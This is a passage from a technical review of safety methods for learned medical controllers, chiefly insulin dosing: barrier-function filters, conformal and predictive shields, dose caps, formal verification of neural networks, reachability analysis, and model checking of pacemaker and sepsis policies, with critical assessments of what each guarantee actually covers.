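$$\nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + B(x)\,u\big) \ge -\beta\, h(x)$$

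Here $f$ describes how the body changes without dosing, $B(x)u$ is the effect of the dose, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. With $\beta$ = 0.05 per minute, glucose may fall by up to 3 mg/dL a minute at 130 mg/dL, by up to 1 at 90, and not at all at 70. Because the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the limit, glucose that starts above 70 can approach it but not cross it.

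The filter chooses from the doses that satisfy the inequality and delivers the one closest to the policy's proposal. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states that, under this filter, a patient who starts in the safe set stays there for all later time. This is the hard guarantee described in the previous section, and the filter solves only one small optimisation problem at each step.

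The method suits insulin dosing poorly because changing the pump rate does not immediately affect how fast glucose rises or falls. It first changes the insulin in the blood, then insulin's action on the tissues, and only then glucose. The dose therefore does not appear in the inequality, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that no controller can enforce the condition in such cases, even with no limit on its output. Higher-order barrier functions get around this by also constraining how quickly the rate of change itself changes. They depend more heavily on the model, because the device has to estimate insulin's action in the tissues from noisy glucose readings.

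A safety filter's optimisation can also have no solution because the actuator cannot meet the safety condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. An insulin pump has it whenever glucose is falling too fast and the pump is already off, since meeting the condition would then require a negative dose.

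Real patients also differ from any model. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proves that its filter keeps the system within its limits as long as disturbances stay within known bounds. The paper also presents a faster learned approximation for small processors, but the proof covers only the exact version. Implant designers would have to choose between the two, because implant chips have little power to spare.

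Some evidence comes from simulated insulin treatment. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) tested a PID controller with a barrier-function layer over three days of unannounced meals. Glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL, but it was above 180 mg/dL for 3.1% of the time. This was an easy test because the simulation modelled the body with only three variables.

### How large should the error margin be?

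A predictive shield uses forecasts in place of a complete model. A neural network trained on glucose records predicts glucose after each candidate dose, and the shield rejects doses predicted to take it too low. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the shield needs a margin. If forecasts can be up to 10 mg/dL too high, keeping glucose from falling below 70 mg/dL means the shield should reject any dose predicted to take it below 80.

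Conformal prediction sets that margin from past errors. Suppose a developer has 99 old forecasts and knows what glucose did after each. She records each forecast's largest overestimate of glucose, sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 95th smallest as the margin. If the next case is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin. This holds for any forecasting model and any pattern of errors, though a poor model gets a wide margin.

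"Like the old ones" means here that the 100 cases must be exchangeable, so that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Glucose data break this condition because readings five minutes apart are closely related, insulin sensitivity changes with illness, growth and time of day, and a new patient may differ from everyone in the old data. The shield also changes which doses the patient receives, so it creates situations that the old data may not contain. Kwon and colleagues note that the formal guarantees of conformal shields often don't carry over when the environment shifts. Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over cases, so the margin can still fail often for a few patients.

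*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) combines RL with a conformal check in a controller called TSODE. The policy proposes a dose of 0 to 3 units of insulin, and a neural network forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes. The check uses past forecast errors to judge whether glucose is likely enough to stay above a threshold without falling too fast. If the proposed dose fails, the software searches for the largest dose that passes and gives no insulin if it finds none. Fixed rules then cap late-night doses and the amount of insulin still active in the body.

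On six virtual adults, TSODE kept glucose in range 83.75% of the time, but glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.83% of the time. (The paper's abstract reports 87.9% in range, which is the average for three of the six.) With a PID controller, glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 21.8% of the time in the same tests, so TSODE was a large improvement on a poor baseline. Its time below 70 mg/dL was still more than twice the 4% that international targets allow.

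Liu and colleagues didn't prove that the check meets its stated probability, and two design choices weaken the check. The 30-minute forecast ends before most of the insulin's effect appears. The software also skips the check when glucose is high and rising, which is when a policy is most likely to propose a large dose. Liu and colleagues also didn't test TSODE without its conformal check, so the results don't show how much the check contributed.

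### The shield of Kwon, Lamp and Feng

Kwon and colleagues built a shield with a stated theorem and tested it much more widely. Their simulated system recommends insulin doses and food, while background insulin stays fixed. The shield can therefore call for carbohydrate, which an insulin pump can't deliver. What it does depends on current glucose:

| Current glucose | What the shield does |
|---|---|
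| Below 60 mg/dL | Pushes for about 15 g of rescue carbohydrate and against any insulin dose, without using a forecast |
| 60 to 80 mg/dL | Pauses forecasting and mostly leaves the decision to the policy |
| 80 mg/dL or more | Forecasts the policy's likeliest doses, each combined with every meal size, and penalises those predicted to take glucose below 80 or too high |

The forecasts extend two hours ahead and come from a set of neural networks that each learn one pattern of how glucose changes over time. For each patient, the software uses regularised least squares, which penalises large weights, to find the weighted mix of patterns that best fits recent data. This adapts the forecasts to the patient without retraining the networks. On simulated data held back from training, the typical error (root mean square) was 4.42 mg/dL, and the margin of 10 mg/dL is roughly twice that.

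The theorem rests on a definition. Let $\hat G_\tau(a)$ be the forecast of glucose at time $\tau$ after action $a$, and $G_\tau(a)$ the true value. The forecaster is $(\varepsilon,\alpha)$-reliable over a horizon $H$ if, for any action $a$,

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{\tau\in[t,\,t+H]} \big(\hat G_\tau(a) - G_\tau(a)\big) \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This condition means that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast is at most $\varepsilon$ too high throughout the horizon. It ignores forecasts that are too low because they only make the shield more cautious. By the theorem, if the shield's threshold is $70+\varepsilon$, any action it permits keeps glucose at 70 or above for the whole horizon with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

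The shield permits an action only if its lowest forecast glucose is at least $70+\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, true glucose is never more than $\varepsilon$ below the forecast, so it is at least $70+\varepsilon-\varepsilon = 70$. With the 10 mg/dL margin, for example, a dose with a lowest forecast of 83 should leave true glucose no lower than 73.

### What the shield achieved

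Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe-RL algorithms on one virtual patient per group and tested them, with and without the shield, on patients not used in training. They report that the shield increased time in range by an average of 6.08 percentage points in type 1 diabetes. That is roughly the average for the six algorithms that improved; the average for all eight is about 4.5. The biggest gains were in type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, where the shield added 14.15 points for PPO-Lag (a Lagrangian method) and 13.54 for CPO.

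They also tried a simple shield based on fixed rules. It forced a rescue meal below 70, blocked insulin doses when glucose was below 100 and falling, and forced a correction dose above 250 if little insulin was still active. These are the type 1 results for four of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
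| | Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| | Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| CUP | None | 74.4% | 11.3% | 5.4% |
| | Fixed rules | 69.1% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| | Predictive | 74.9% | 10.2% | 5.7% |
| PCPO | None | 34.6% | 7.6% | 36.7% |
| | Fixed rules | 34.3% | 4.0% | 39.1% |
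| | Predictive | 34.9% | 6.2% | 36.9% |

The predictive shield did little for CUP or PCPO. PCPO had failed even on its training patient. The shield chooses among a policy's most likely actions, so it can't help much when all of them are bad.

In type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules prevented lows better than the predictive shield with all eight algorithms. Under the shield, low events still ranged from 4% to 10%. Kwon and colleagues treat the rules as a failure because time in range usually fell under them, but someone who mainly fears a severe low at night might reasonably choose the rules and accept more highs.

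In people with type 2 diabetes who had no pump, the predictive shield sometimes made glucose less steady. With PPO-Lag, time in range rose by 4.46 points, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) also rose, by 4.39. With two other algorithms, the coefficient of variation rose by about 5 points while time in range rose by less than one. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly, and consider the trade-off acceptable. That seems reasonable when lows become rarer, but much less so when time in range improves by less than one point.

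The main tests also assumed that patients always follow the advice. When simulated patients accepted only half of it, time in range with the shield was lower for all eight algorithms. The shield still added 1.9 to 5.0 points, which was less than with full compliance for four algorithms and slightly more for the other four.

With most of the algorithms, the shield intervened in more than a quarter of decisions, so it was responsible for a good part of the control. Test runs on server processors took 84 to 434 seconds with the shield, compared with 2 to 11 seconds without it. The shield might be fast enough for an insulin pump, which has five minutes between decisions, but a pacemaker has less than a second.

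### Does the theorem cover the software?

The theorem assumes the shield forbids every action that fails the check, but the software only makes such actions less likely. At its mildest setting, it divides the policy's weight on a dangerous dose by about 150. If the policy put 99% of its weight on that dose and 1% on a safe one, a device choosing at random according to the adjusted weights would still give the dangerous dose 40% of the time. The strongest setting reduces this to 0.003%. The software also checks only the policy's few most likely doses, and penalising any of them shifts weight onto doses it has not checked.

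Kwon and colleagues paused the forecast between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors made the shield repeatedly recommend rescue food. The theorem therefore doesn't apply in that range. A fixed rule still discourages larger doses at 70 and above, and the simulator blocks insulin when glucose is below 70. But the rescue rule starts only at 60, when the patient is already well below the limit that the theorem is meant to protect.

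Nobody estimated $\alpha$, so although twice the typical error is a sensible margin, it isn't a bound that holds with a known probability. On test patients with type 1 diabetes, the average absolute error was about 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children, all larger than the margin of 10. If errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, an adult's forecast would be more than 10 mg/dL too high about 27% of the time, and a child's about 40%.

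Even when $\alpha$ is known, the bound applies to one action fixed in advance, but the shield compares several. The more forecasts it makes, the greater the chance that at least one is over-optimistic enough to let a dangerous dose through. With $k$ candidates, that chance can be as high as $k\alpha$, which is 10% for ten candidates and an $\alpha$ of 1%.

The risk of at least one failure grows over a full day. A device that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Adding up a 1% risk for each gives an upper bound of 288%, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100%. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a day would be 94%. Successive forecasts overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it can't be calculated from the theorem. Guaranteeing a daily risk of at most 1% by adding the risks requires an $\alpha$ of about 0.0035%,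 or a tenth of that with ten candidates.

Conformal prediction can't easily supply such a small $\alpha$, because it would need at least 28,799 exchangeable past cases, even with only one candidate per decision. One person provides 12 separate two-hour windows a day, so collecting that many cases would take more than six years, and the person's body would change in that time.

The two-hour horizon is also too short, because injected insulin can take up to six hours to act fully. A dose can pass the check and still cause low blood glucose in the third hour. A shield computed by backward search has no such cut-off, because it checks whether the patient can stay safe indefinitely.

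Developers could easily fix some of these faults by forbidding unsafe doses outright, forecasting the effect of every dose and specifying what to do when no dose passes. Achieving a sufficiently small $\alpha$ is much harder, because it requires forecasts that are almost never badly wrong for a patient new to the software. For now, the simulated results are better evidence for this shield than its theorem is.

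### A guarantee without a patient-specific model

The Glycemic Safety Tube of Singh and colleagues involves no learning and is a complete controller, though it could in principle take over when a learned policy misbehaves. They claim that it keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL for every patient within stated bounds, without fitting a model to the individual. Their proof uses the Bergman minimal model:

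$$\dot G = -S_G G - X(G+G_b) + D,\qquad \dot X = -P_2X + P_3I,\qquad \dot I = -n(I+I_b) + u/V$$

$G$ is glucose relative to its resting level $G_b$, $X$ is insulin's action on the tissues, and $I$ is insulin in the blood relative to its resting level $I_b$. $D$ is glucose arriving from food, $u$ is the pump rate, $V$ is the volume in which insulin spreads, and the other letters are rates that vary between patients. The controller converts high glucose into a demand for insulin action, that demand into a target for blood insulin, and the target into a pump rate. It calls for no extra insulin action when glucose is below 125 mg/dL.

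Singh and colleagues call the method model-free, but the device can't measure $X$ or $I$, so it estimates them using this same model with average values for the population.

The proof holds only under certain feasibility conditions. In the following formulas, a line above or below a letter marks its highest or lowest permitted value. $\kappa_1$ is the largest insulin action the controller can demand, and $\kappa_2$ is the largest blood insulin it can demand. $\Delta$ is the estimation error. $p$ is the gap allowed between demand and estimate at the start, and $q$ is the gap allowed later. $r_I$ is the fastest change in blood insulin the controller may need, including an allowance for error.

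| What must hold | Condition |
|---|---|
| At the upper limit, insulin action outweighs the largest meal | $(\kappa_1 - p_X - \Delta_X)(\overline G + G_b) > \overline D$ |
| At the lower limit, the body raises glucose faster than leftover insulin lowers it | $-\underline S_G\,\underline G > (p_X+\Delta_X)(\underline G+G_b)$ |
| The maximum dose rate can raise blood insulin fast enough | $\overline u/V - \overline n(\kappa_2 - q_I + \Delta_I + I_b) > r_I$ |
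| With the pump off, the body clears insulin fast enough | $\underline n(q_I - \Delta_I + I_b) > r_I$ |

Two similar conditions require insulin action to rise and fade fast enough.

These conditions are strict at the published values. With a resting glucose of 80 mg/dL and average patient values, the second condition requires $p_X+\Delta_X$ to be below 0.004 per minute. The condition on fading then allows the demand for insulin action to change by less than 0.0001 per minute in each minute. A 70-gram meal can add roughly 4 to 5 mg/dL a minute at its peak, and the first condition then requires a demand of at least 0.025 per minute at the upper limit. At the permitted rate, demand would take more than four hours to reach that level, and glucose would have peaked long before then. An ordinary large lunch therefore seems to violate the conditions.

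Singh and colleagues' controller handled 70-gram lunches well in their tests. In 300 simulations on the three-variable model that varied patient values, meals or both, glucose stayed in range 100% of the time. The theorem's conditions are probably far stricter than necessary, in which case the theorem doesn't explain the good results. Readers can't check the conditions directly because the paper doesn't list the gains or error bounds used.

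Two other assumptions fail in daily life. The proof requires $D$ to be zero or positive, so food may add glucose but only insulin may remove extra glucose, whereas exercise removes it too. The proof also assumes that estimation error never exceeds three standard deviations. Even if errors were normally distributed, with a reading every five minutes, each estimate's error would exceed that limit about once every 31 hours.

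The most serious problem is that insulin cannot be withdrawn once delivered, so the conditions rely on the body to clear it after the pump stops. In the model, insulin goes straight into the blood, where half of it is gone in seven or eight minutes. But a real pump puts insulin under the skin, and it keeps entering the blood from there long after the pump has switched off. Singh and colleagues leave delivery under the skin and sensor delay to future work.

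They also tested the controller on the 13-variable simulator, which the proof doesn't cover. With three unannounced meals, six virtual patients spent 93.4% of the time in range, 6.6% above 180 and none below 70. Glucose left the tube only on the high side, which is less dangerous, and many commercial systems do worse. Six virtual patients are too few to reveal much about rare lows.

### Limiting the size of a mistake

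In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) built a safeguard that doesn't rely on accurate forecasts. Every five minutes, a neural network and a simple PID controller each calculate a dose. The software tracks how much more insulin the network has given over the past three hours than the PID controller would have, and caps this excess at three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin.

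The reasoning is that all correct dosing methods give about the same total insulin over a long enough period and differ mainly in timing. The network is therefore allowed to give insulin before an expected meal, but only up to a fixed amount. If the meal never comes, the body's own glucose production should use up the excess over the next three hours. For an adult who needs 1 unit an hour, the cap is 3 units. The RL policy of Huang and colleagues would reach such a cap almost at once, because its top setting would deliver 25 units in five minutes.

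The cap limits the overdose but not how far glucose falls, and Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction might still cause low glucose. Three units too many could be serious for someone who is very sensitive to insulin or has just been running. The method also relies on the simple controller being safe and the background rate being right, since overestimating that rate loosens the cap. Its advantage over the other shields described here is that seven people have used the system. The system's network predicted meals and was not an RL policy, but the cap would work the same way for an RL policy.

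## Can the learned controller itself be formally verified?

A shield checks each dose while the device is running. Formal verification is an attempt to prove mathematically, before the device runs, that a controller meets its written specification in every case the specification covers. Testing covers only the cases that someone thought to run. Proof suits a frozen policy best, because online adaptation keeps changing the policy and each change would need a new proof.

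An engineer who calls a controller "verified" may have proved something about its code, its neural network's outputs, or the controller together with a model of the patient. The claims in this table are invented examples.

| What the proof covers | Example of a proved claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program never divides by zero and always stops the pump when the user presses "stop" | Whether the doses it computes are good ones |
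| The network's inputs and outputs | When glucose is below 80 mg/dL and falling, the network never proposes more than 0.1 units | What a series of permitted doses does to the patient |
| Controller and patient model together | From any starting glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL, glucose stays above 70 all night | Whether the patient behaves like the model |

### Device code

Pacemakers and defibrillators run 80,000 to 100,000 lines of code, according to *Translating a VDM Model of a Medical Device into Kapture* (2025), which concerns the formal specification of a brain implant that uses light to prevent seizures. Much can go wrong in that code even when the therapy rule is correct. For example, a proof about dosing would not have detected the fault in an iPhone app for Tandem's insulin pump. The app drained the pump's battery, so pumps shut down early, and the fault led to 224 reported injuries.

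Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe the main techniques in *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device). Static analysis considers every state a program could reach, without running it, and can rule out faults such as numerical overflow. Deductive verification gives each piece of code a contract stating what its caller must provide and what the code must deliver. A prover checks that the code meets the contract for every permitted input. *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) applies deductive verification to the user interface of the T34, a portable syringe pump, using SPARK Ada, a programming language with its own proof tool.

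Verifying the code is the easy part for a learned policy. The program that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds, and the policy's behaviour depends on thousands of numerical weights learned in training. A proof about the code can show that the device does the arithmetic correctly, but not that the policy is safe.

### The network's inputs and outputs

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call a proof about a single decision "step-wise". The engineer specifies a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of forbidden outputs. The network $f$ fails if

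$$\exists\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y$$

For a pump, $X$ might contain every recent history in which glucose is below 80 and falling, and $Y$ every dose above 0.1 units. A solver either finds a history in $X$ for which the controller gives a dose in $Y$, or proves that there is none.

Verifying a neural network is difficult because of the number of cases a solver may have to check. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive signal and block a negative one. For any given pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, but 16 units have up to 65,536 patterns, and each further unit doubles that maximum. The problem is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

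Small networks can be formally checked, and the results can be very revealing. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) tested whether extra insulin always lowers the predictions of three networks that forecast glucose an hour ahead, the kind a controller might use to compare doses. They gave two copies of a network the same history, except that one copy's history included up to 0.1 units more insulin at one moment. A solver then calculated the largest possible difference between the two predictions.

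Two of the three networks failed. In one example, built on real readings from a clinical trial, glucose had dropped to 43 mg/dL. Adding 0.1 units of insulin 15 minutes earlier raised the network's prediction from 181 to 208 mg/dL. A controller that relied on this network might treat a severe low with more insulin. Kushner and colleagues suggest that a network can learn this error because people take large doses just before they eat, and without information about meals, the network associates the insulin with the rise that follows.

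Ordinary testing would have missed the fault, because all three networks had a typical error of 46 or 47 mg/dL. The network that passed did so because Kushner and colleagues had restricted the signs of its weights so that more insulin could never raise the predicted glucose. This restriction barely reduced its accuracy. However, a network with a typical error of 46 mg/dL can still cause a controller to make many other mistakes.

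A step-wise proof also doesn't account for the cumulative dose. The invented rule in the table would allow 0.1 units every five minutes while glucose falls, which adds up to 1.2 units in an hour. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can behave well at every step and still become unsafe as errors accumulate. Only three of the verification methods they compare cover more than one decision.

### Following a whole set of patients at once

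Reachability analysis examines the controller and the patient model together, as a closed loop. Starting from a whole set of states, it computes step by step which states the loop can reach and checks whether any of them is unsafe. The exact set of reachable states is usually too complicated to compute, so the software calculates a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it.

Suppose glucose $G$ lies in [100, 120], the dose is $u = \max(0,\ 0.02(G-110))$, and the next glucose is $G - 50u$. Plain interval arithmetic computes the range of each quantity separately. The dose lies in [0, 0.2], so $50u$ lies in [0, 10]. The resulting bounds on the next glucose are [100 − 10, 120 − 0] = [90, 120].

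The true range is [100, 110]. At 110 or below, the controller gives no insulin and glucose stays the same. Above 110, the dose brings glucose to exactly 110; from 120, for example, 0.2 units lower it by 10. Interval arithmetic went wrong because it combined a glucose of 100 with the dose for 120, a pairing this controller never produces.

The next step starts from the inflated range, so the error grows. The second step gives [80, 120], the third [70, 120] and the fourth [60, 120]. By then the analysis can't rule out hypoglycaemia, although the true glucose has stayed between 100 and 110 since the first step. The controller is safe in the model if the computed range stays inside the safe set, but if the range extends outside it, the engineer can't tell from the calculation whether the danger is real or the bound is loose.

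Splitting the starting range gives a tighter result. Separate calculations for [100, 110], [110, 115] and [115, 120] give a combined range of [100, 115], and finer pieces bring it closer to the true range. But with ten variables, cutting each range into quarters makes more than a million boxes. A better remedy is to keep the formula that links dose to glucose. Between 110 and 120, $G - 50 \times 0.02(G-110)$ simplifies to 110, which removes the false combinations of dose and glucose. The equations in real patient models don't simplify so neatly, so the software approximates them with simpler formulas and adds an error band at each step. Marzari and colleagues point out that the bounds still loosen as the horizon grows.

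### Insulin controllers

In *Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model*, Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2017) carried out such an analysis for a full night, covering 720 minutes in 144 steps. They built their controller as a test case, not for clinical use. It switches between five preset insulin rates as glucose crosses 80, 120, 180 and 300 mg/dL. The patient starts with glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dL, eats 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate, and wears a sensor that can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction.

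Whenever the computed range straddled a threshold, the controller might have chosen either rate, so the software had to follow both. To stop the branches from multiplying, Chen and colleagues merged branches from the same moment into a single box, which loosened the bounds. Each run took about four or five minutes.

With the first set of insulin rates, glucose could never fall below 70 mg/dL, but its computed range extended above 300. Glucose never got that high in simulations, so the bound may have been loose. Higher rates provably kept glucose between 70 and 300 all night. Neither set achieved the third goal of keeping glucose between 70 and 180 for the last two hours before waking.

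The proof covers many dinners but only one patient, because the ten-variable model uses a single published set of parameters. Chen and colleagues also replaced the equations for digestion with a simpler curve. They estimate that the two can differ by about 0.03 per gram eaten, in the model's units, while the curve peaks at only about 0.10. They didn't widen the bounds to allow for this, arguing that the original equations are approximations too. That is fair, but the result holds only for the simplified meals.

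*Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2019) uses software to search for PID settings that make an insulin controller meet a 24-hour safety requirement. Its plots mark glucose levels of 4 to 16 mmol/L (72 to 288 mg/dL) as healthy, although the usual target it cites ends at 11 mmol/L (198 mg/dL). A reader who saw only the word "safe" might assume the narrower range.

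The table below compares these two studies with the Glycemic Safety Tube of Singh and colleagues, discussed in the previous section.

| Study | Controller | Patient model | Horizon | What may vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Five preset rates | 10 variables, one parameter set | 12 hours | Starting glucose, meal size, sensor error |
| *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* | PID | 9 variables | 24 hours | Meals |
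| Singh and colleagues | Three-stage formula | 3 variables | Unlimited | Patient parameters and meals, within bounds |

The widest guarantee is for the simplest patient model, probably because every added variable makes a general argument harder. All three controllers are also hand-designed. A comparable proof for a learned insulin controller would be considerably harder, because a neural-network policy would add its own loose bounds to those of the patient model at every step. Kushner and colleagues checked networks that only predict glucose, and they did so without connecting them in a loop with a patient model.

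When a proof is out of reach, engineers can search for failures, a method called falsification. Software varies the meals and sensor errors in a simulation, moving towards the combinations that bring the patient closest to harm. Chen and colleagues describe one such search on a PID controller, which found violations of three of about six requirements. It found no violations of the three requirements that ruled out prolonged low and high glucose, but this does not prove that the controller always meets them.

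*Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control* reports a search for failures in a more realistic system. According to Chen and colleagues, the investigators tested the unmodified software of a controller that switches the insulin pump off when it predicts low blood glucose, and that patients had already used in outpatient trials. The search found patterns of sensor error that made the prediction wrong and kept the pump from switching off when it should. For a developer, a concrete failure in the real software may be more useful than a proof about a simplified version.

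### Pacemakers and defibrillators

Cardiac devices have a longer record. In 2007 researchers at McMaster University invited others to verify a pacemaker, and the manufacturer Boston Scientific published the specification of an earlier pacemaker for the purpose. *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013), one of many responses, models the pacemaker's components and the heart's normal and diseased behaviour, and checks them with SPIN, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows.

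Pacemakers suit this approach because so much of their behaviour depends on timing. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (2018) describes a heart model by Jiang and colleagues built from timed automata, which have a limited number of conditions, such as "resting" or "unable to beat again yet", and clocks that determine when the heart may move from one to the next. A checker can then search for any sequence of natural and paced beats that leads to too long a pause. *Show, Don't Tell* (2024) reports that a 2012 study ran extensive checks of this sort, including for pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, in which the device responds to the effects of its own pulses and drives the heart too fast.

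Defibrillators are harder to verify because they have to recognise a dangerous rhythm from the shape of an electrical signal as well as its timing. *Model Checking Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (2015) models the heart and defibrillator together and proves that the model's infinitely many states fall into finitely many groups, with the states in each group behaving alike, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle.

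These heart models are designed to cover a wide range of behaviour. *Towards the Emulation of the Cardiac Conduction System for Pacemaker Testing* (2016) explains that they may allow behaviour that no real heart could produce, so engineers must use a more detailed model to recheck any fault they find. However, a pacemaker that is safe with every heart the model allows is also safe with every real heart, provided the model leaves none out.

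The proofs concern rules that people wrote. *Show, Don't Tell* uses RL to produce a pacemaker's logic, and learns the reward from expert demonstrations because written requirements are hard for engineers to translate into formal logic. That saves labour, but a verifier still needs a specification. If developers took it from the same demonstrations, they would be checking that the pacemaker imitates the examples, including any mistakes or omissions.

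### Model checking a learned sepsis policy

Reachability analysis treats a one-in-a-million outcome the same as a common one. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely each outcome is, and it already works on trained neural-network policies, as long as the patient model has a manageable number of states.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) illustrates the method with a toy model. Treatment A saves 30% of patients at once and moves the other 70% to an intermediate state, where 80% survive, so total survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. Treatment B kills 60% and moves 40% to the same intermediate state, so total survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%. Once a policy fixes the treatment for each state, the model becomes a Markov chain, a network of states with known probabilities of moving between them, and the checker solves it exactly.

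The real study concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The patient model is a public benchmark based on about 17,000 intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. Its makers described each patient's condition with 47 measurements, grouped similar conditions, and used the records to estimate how often patients moved between groups under each treatment. The model has 717 states and 25 actions, one for each combination of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

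Gross first computed what any policy could achieve in this model, then trained a neural network and checked it. The software, COOL-MC, starts from the initial state, looks up the network's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats until it finds no new ones. It passes the resulting chain to a model checker, which evaluates queries written in a formal logic. For example, $P_{\max}(\neg\,\text{high\_sofa}\ \mathcal{U}\ \text{survived})$ is the highest achievable probability of surviving without ever entering the worst quarter of states for organ failure.

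| Question | Answer in the model |
|---|---|
| Highest survival under any policy | 87.5% |
| Lowest survival under any policy | 63.3% |
| Highest chance of surviving without severe organ failure | 46.7% |
| Survival under the trained policy | 87.5% |
| Patients who survive under it with no fluids or vasopressors at any point | 21.6% |
| Patients who at some point get maximum fluids and no vasopressors | 54.1% |
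| Patients who at some point get the maximum of both | 10.3% |

The trained policy matched the best possible survival, but Gross had first trained the network to copy an optimal policy from the model checker. During the RL phase, a shield then replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The match shows that the network learned the optimal actions it was given, but it is weak evidence that RL would have found them unaided.

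Measuring which inputs the policy relied on revealed a possible problem that the survival figure had not shown. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy had learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. In the records, past doses are a good guide to how ill the patient is because they reflect what doctors saw at the bedside. That may no longer hold once the policy itself chooses the doses.

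The 87.5% is exact for the benchmark but only an estimate, of unknown accuracy, for real patients. The 17,000 records are spread over nearly 18,000 combinations of state and action. Each record covers several decisions, but some combinations must still be rare, and the checker treats their estimated probabilities as exact. Gross also warns that medical practice has changed since the data were collected, and repeats the advice of the benchmark's makers not to base treatment on it.

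COOL-MC avoids verifying a network over a continuous range of inputs by evaluating the policy only at one representative point for each state. A real patient's 47 measurements will almost never match such a point, and the proof doesn't cover what the network would do between these points. The method also requires policies that depend only on the current state. An insulin policy needs a history of glucose and doses, and adding that history to the state would make the model far larger.

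Some healthcare problems come closer to meeting these conditions. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a learned policy for ordering blood and found a 2.9% chance of running out of platelets within 200 steps. A blood bank knows exactly how its stock ages, so demand is the main uncertainty, whereas nearly everything between a patient's treatment and its outcome has to be estimated.

### The case for proof, and the weakest link

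Malhotra and colleagues make the strongest recent case for formal methods in artificial organs. They argue that testing finds only the failures someone thought to test for, while a device that runs for months inside a patient will eventually encounter the others. They point to the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, where formal proof replaced unit testing and the developers report no faults since the line opened in 1998. Before NASA launched its Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis found five timing faults that the developers said testing would have missed.

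Some of the authors have a commercial interest, as they include the chief executive and chief technology officer of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. At one point they promise a device that "will never compromise a patient's life", which no proof can guarantee. Elsewhere they acknowledge that a proof holds only for the properties someone wrote down, under the recorded assumptions, and as far as the model matches the real system.

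Their precedents support proofs about code better than proofs about patients. Engineers designed the Métro's tracks and signals and can look up how they work, but they have no such design to consult for the pancreas. Chen and colleagues' model omits exercise, prolonged fasting and the hormones that counteract low blood sugar, even though the FDA accepts simulations with the underlying model in place of animal trials. Kushner and colleagues report that attempts to fit such models to individual patients have had limited success, because the models have many parameters and depend on quantities that are hard or impossible to measure. *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control* likewise calls for models that reproduce more of what real patient data contain.

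The physiological model is usually the least reliable part of a closed-loop proof, and a better theorem prover won't improve it. Proofs about code and single decisions depend much less on physiology. A manufacturer could already prove that a small network never outputs a large dose when glucose is low, and there seems to be little reason to omit this check.

Malhotra and colleagues also propose turning a proof's unproven assumptions into monitors that run alongside the device. A reachability analysis suits this because it predicts a range for every moment of the night. If a patient starts within the permitted limits and a reading later falls outside that range by more than the sensor's error, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false for that patient. The device could then switch to a simpler mode and alert someone, though the warning might come late because insulin would already be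 under the skin.

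## Does a guarantee survive a new patient?

Chen and colleagues' proof for the overnight period covered many dinners but only one set of patient parameters. Limits imposed during training have a similar weakness, because they hold for the simulated patients and a different person will use the device. That person's body will also change over the years, as will the hardware.

### What varies

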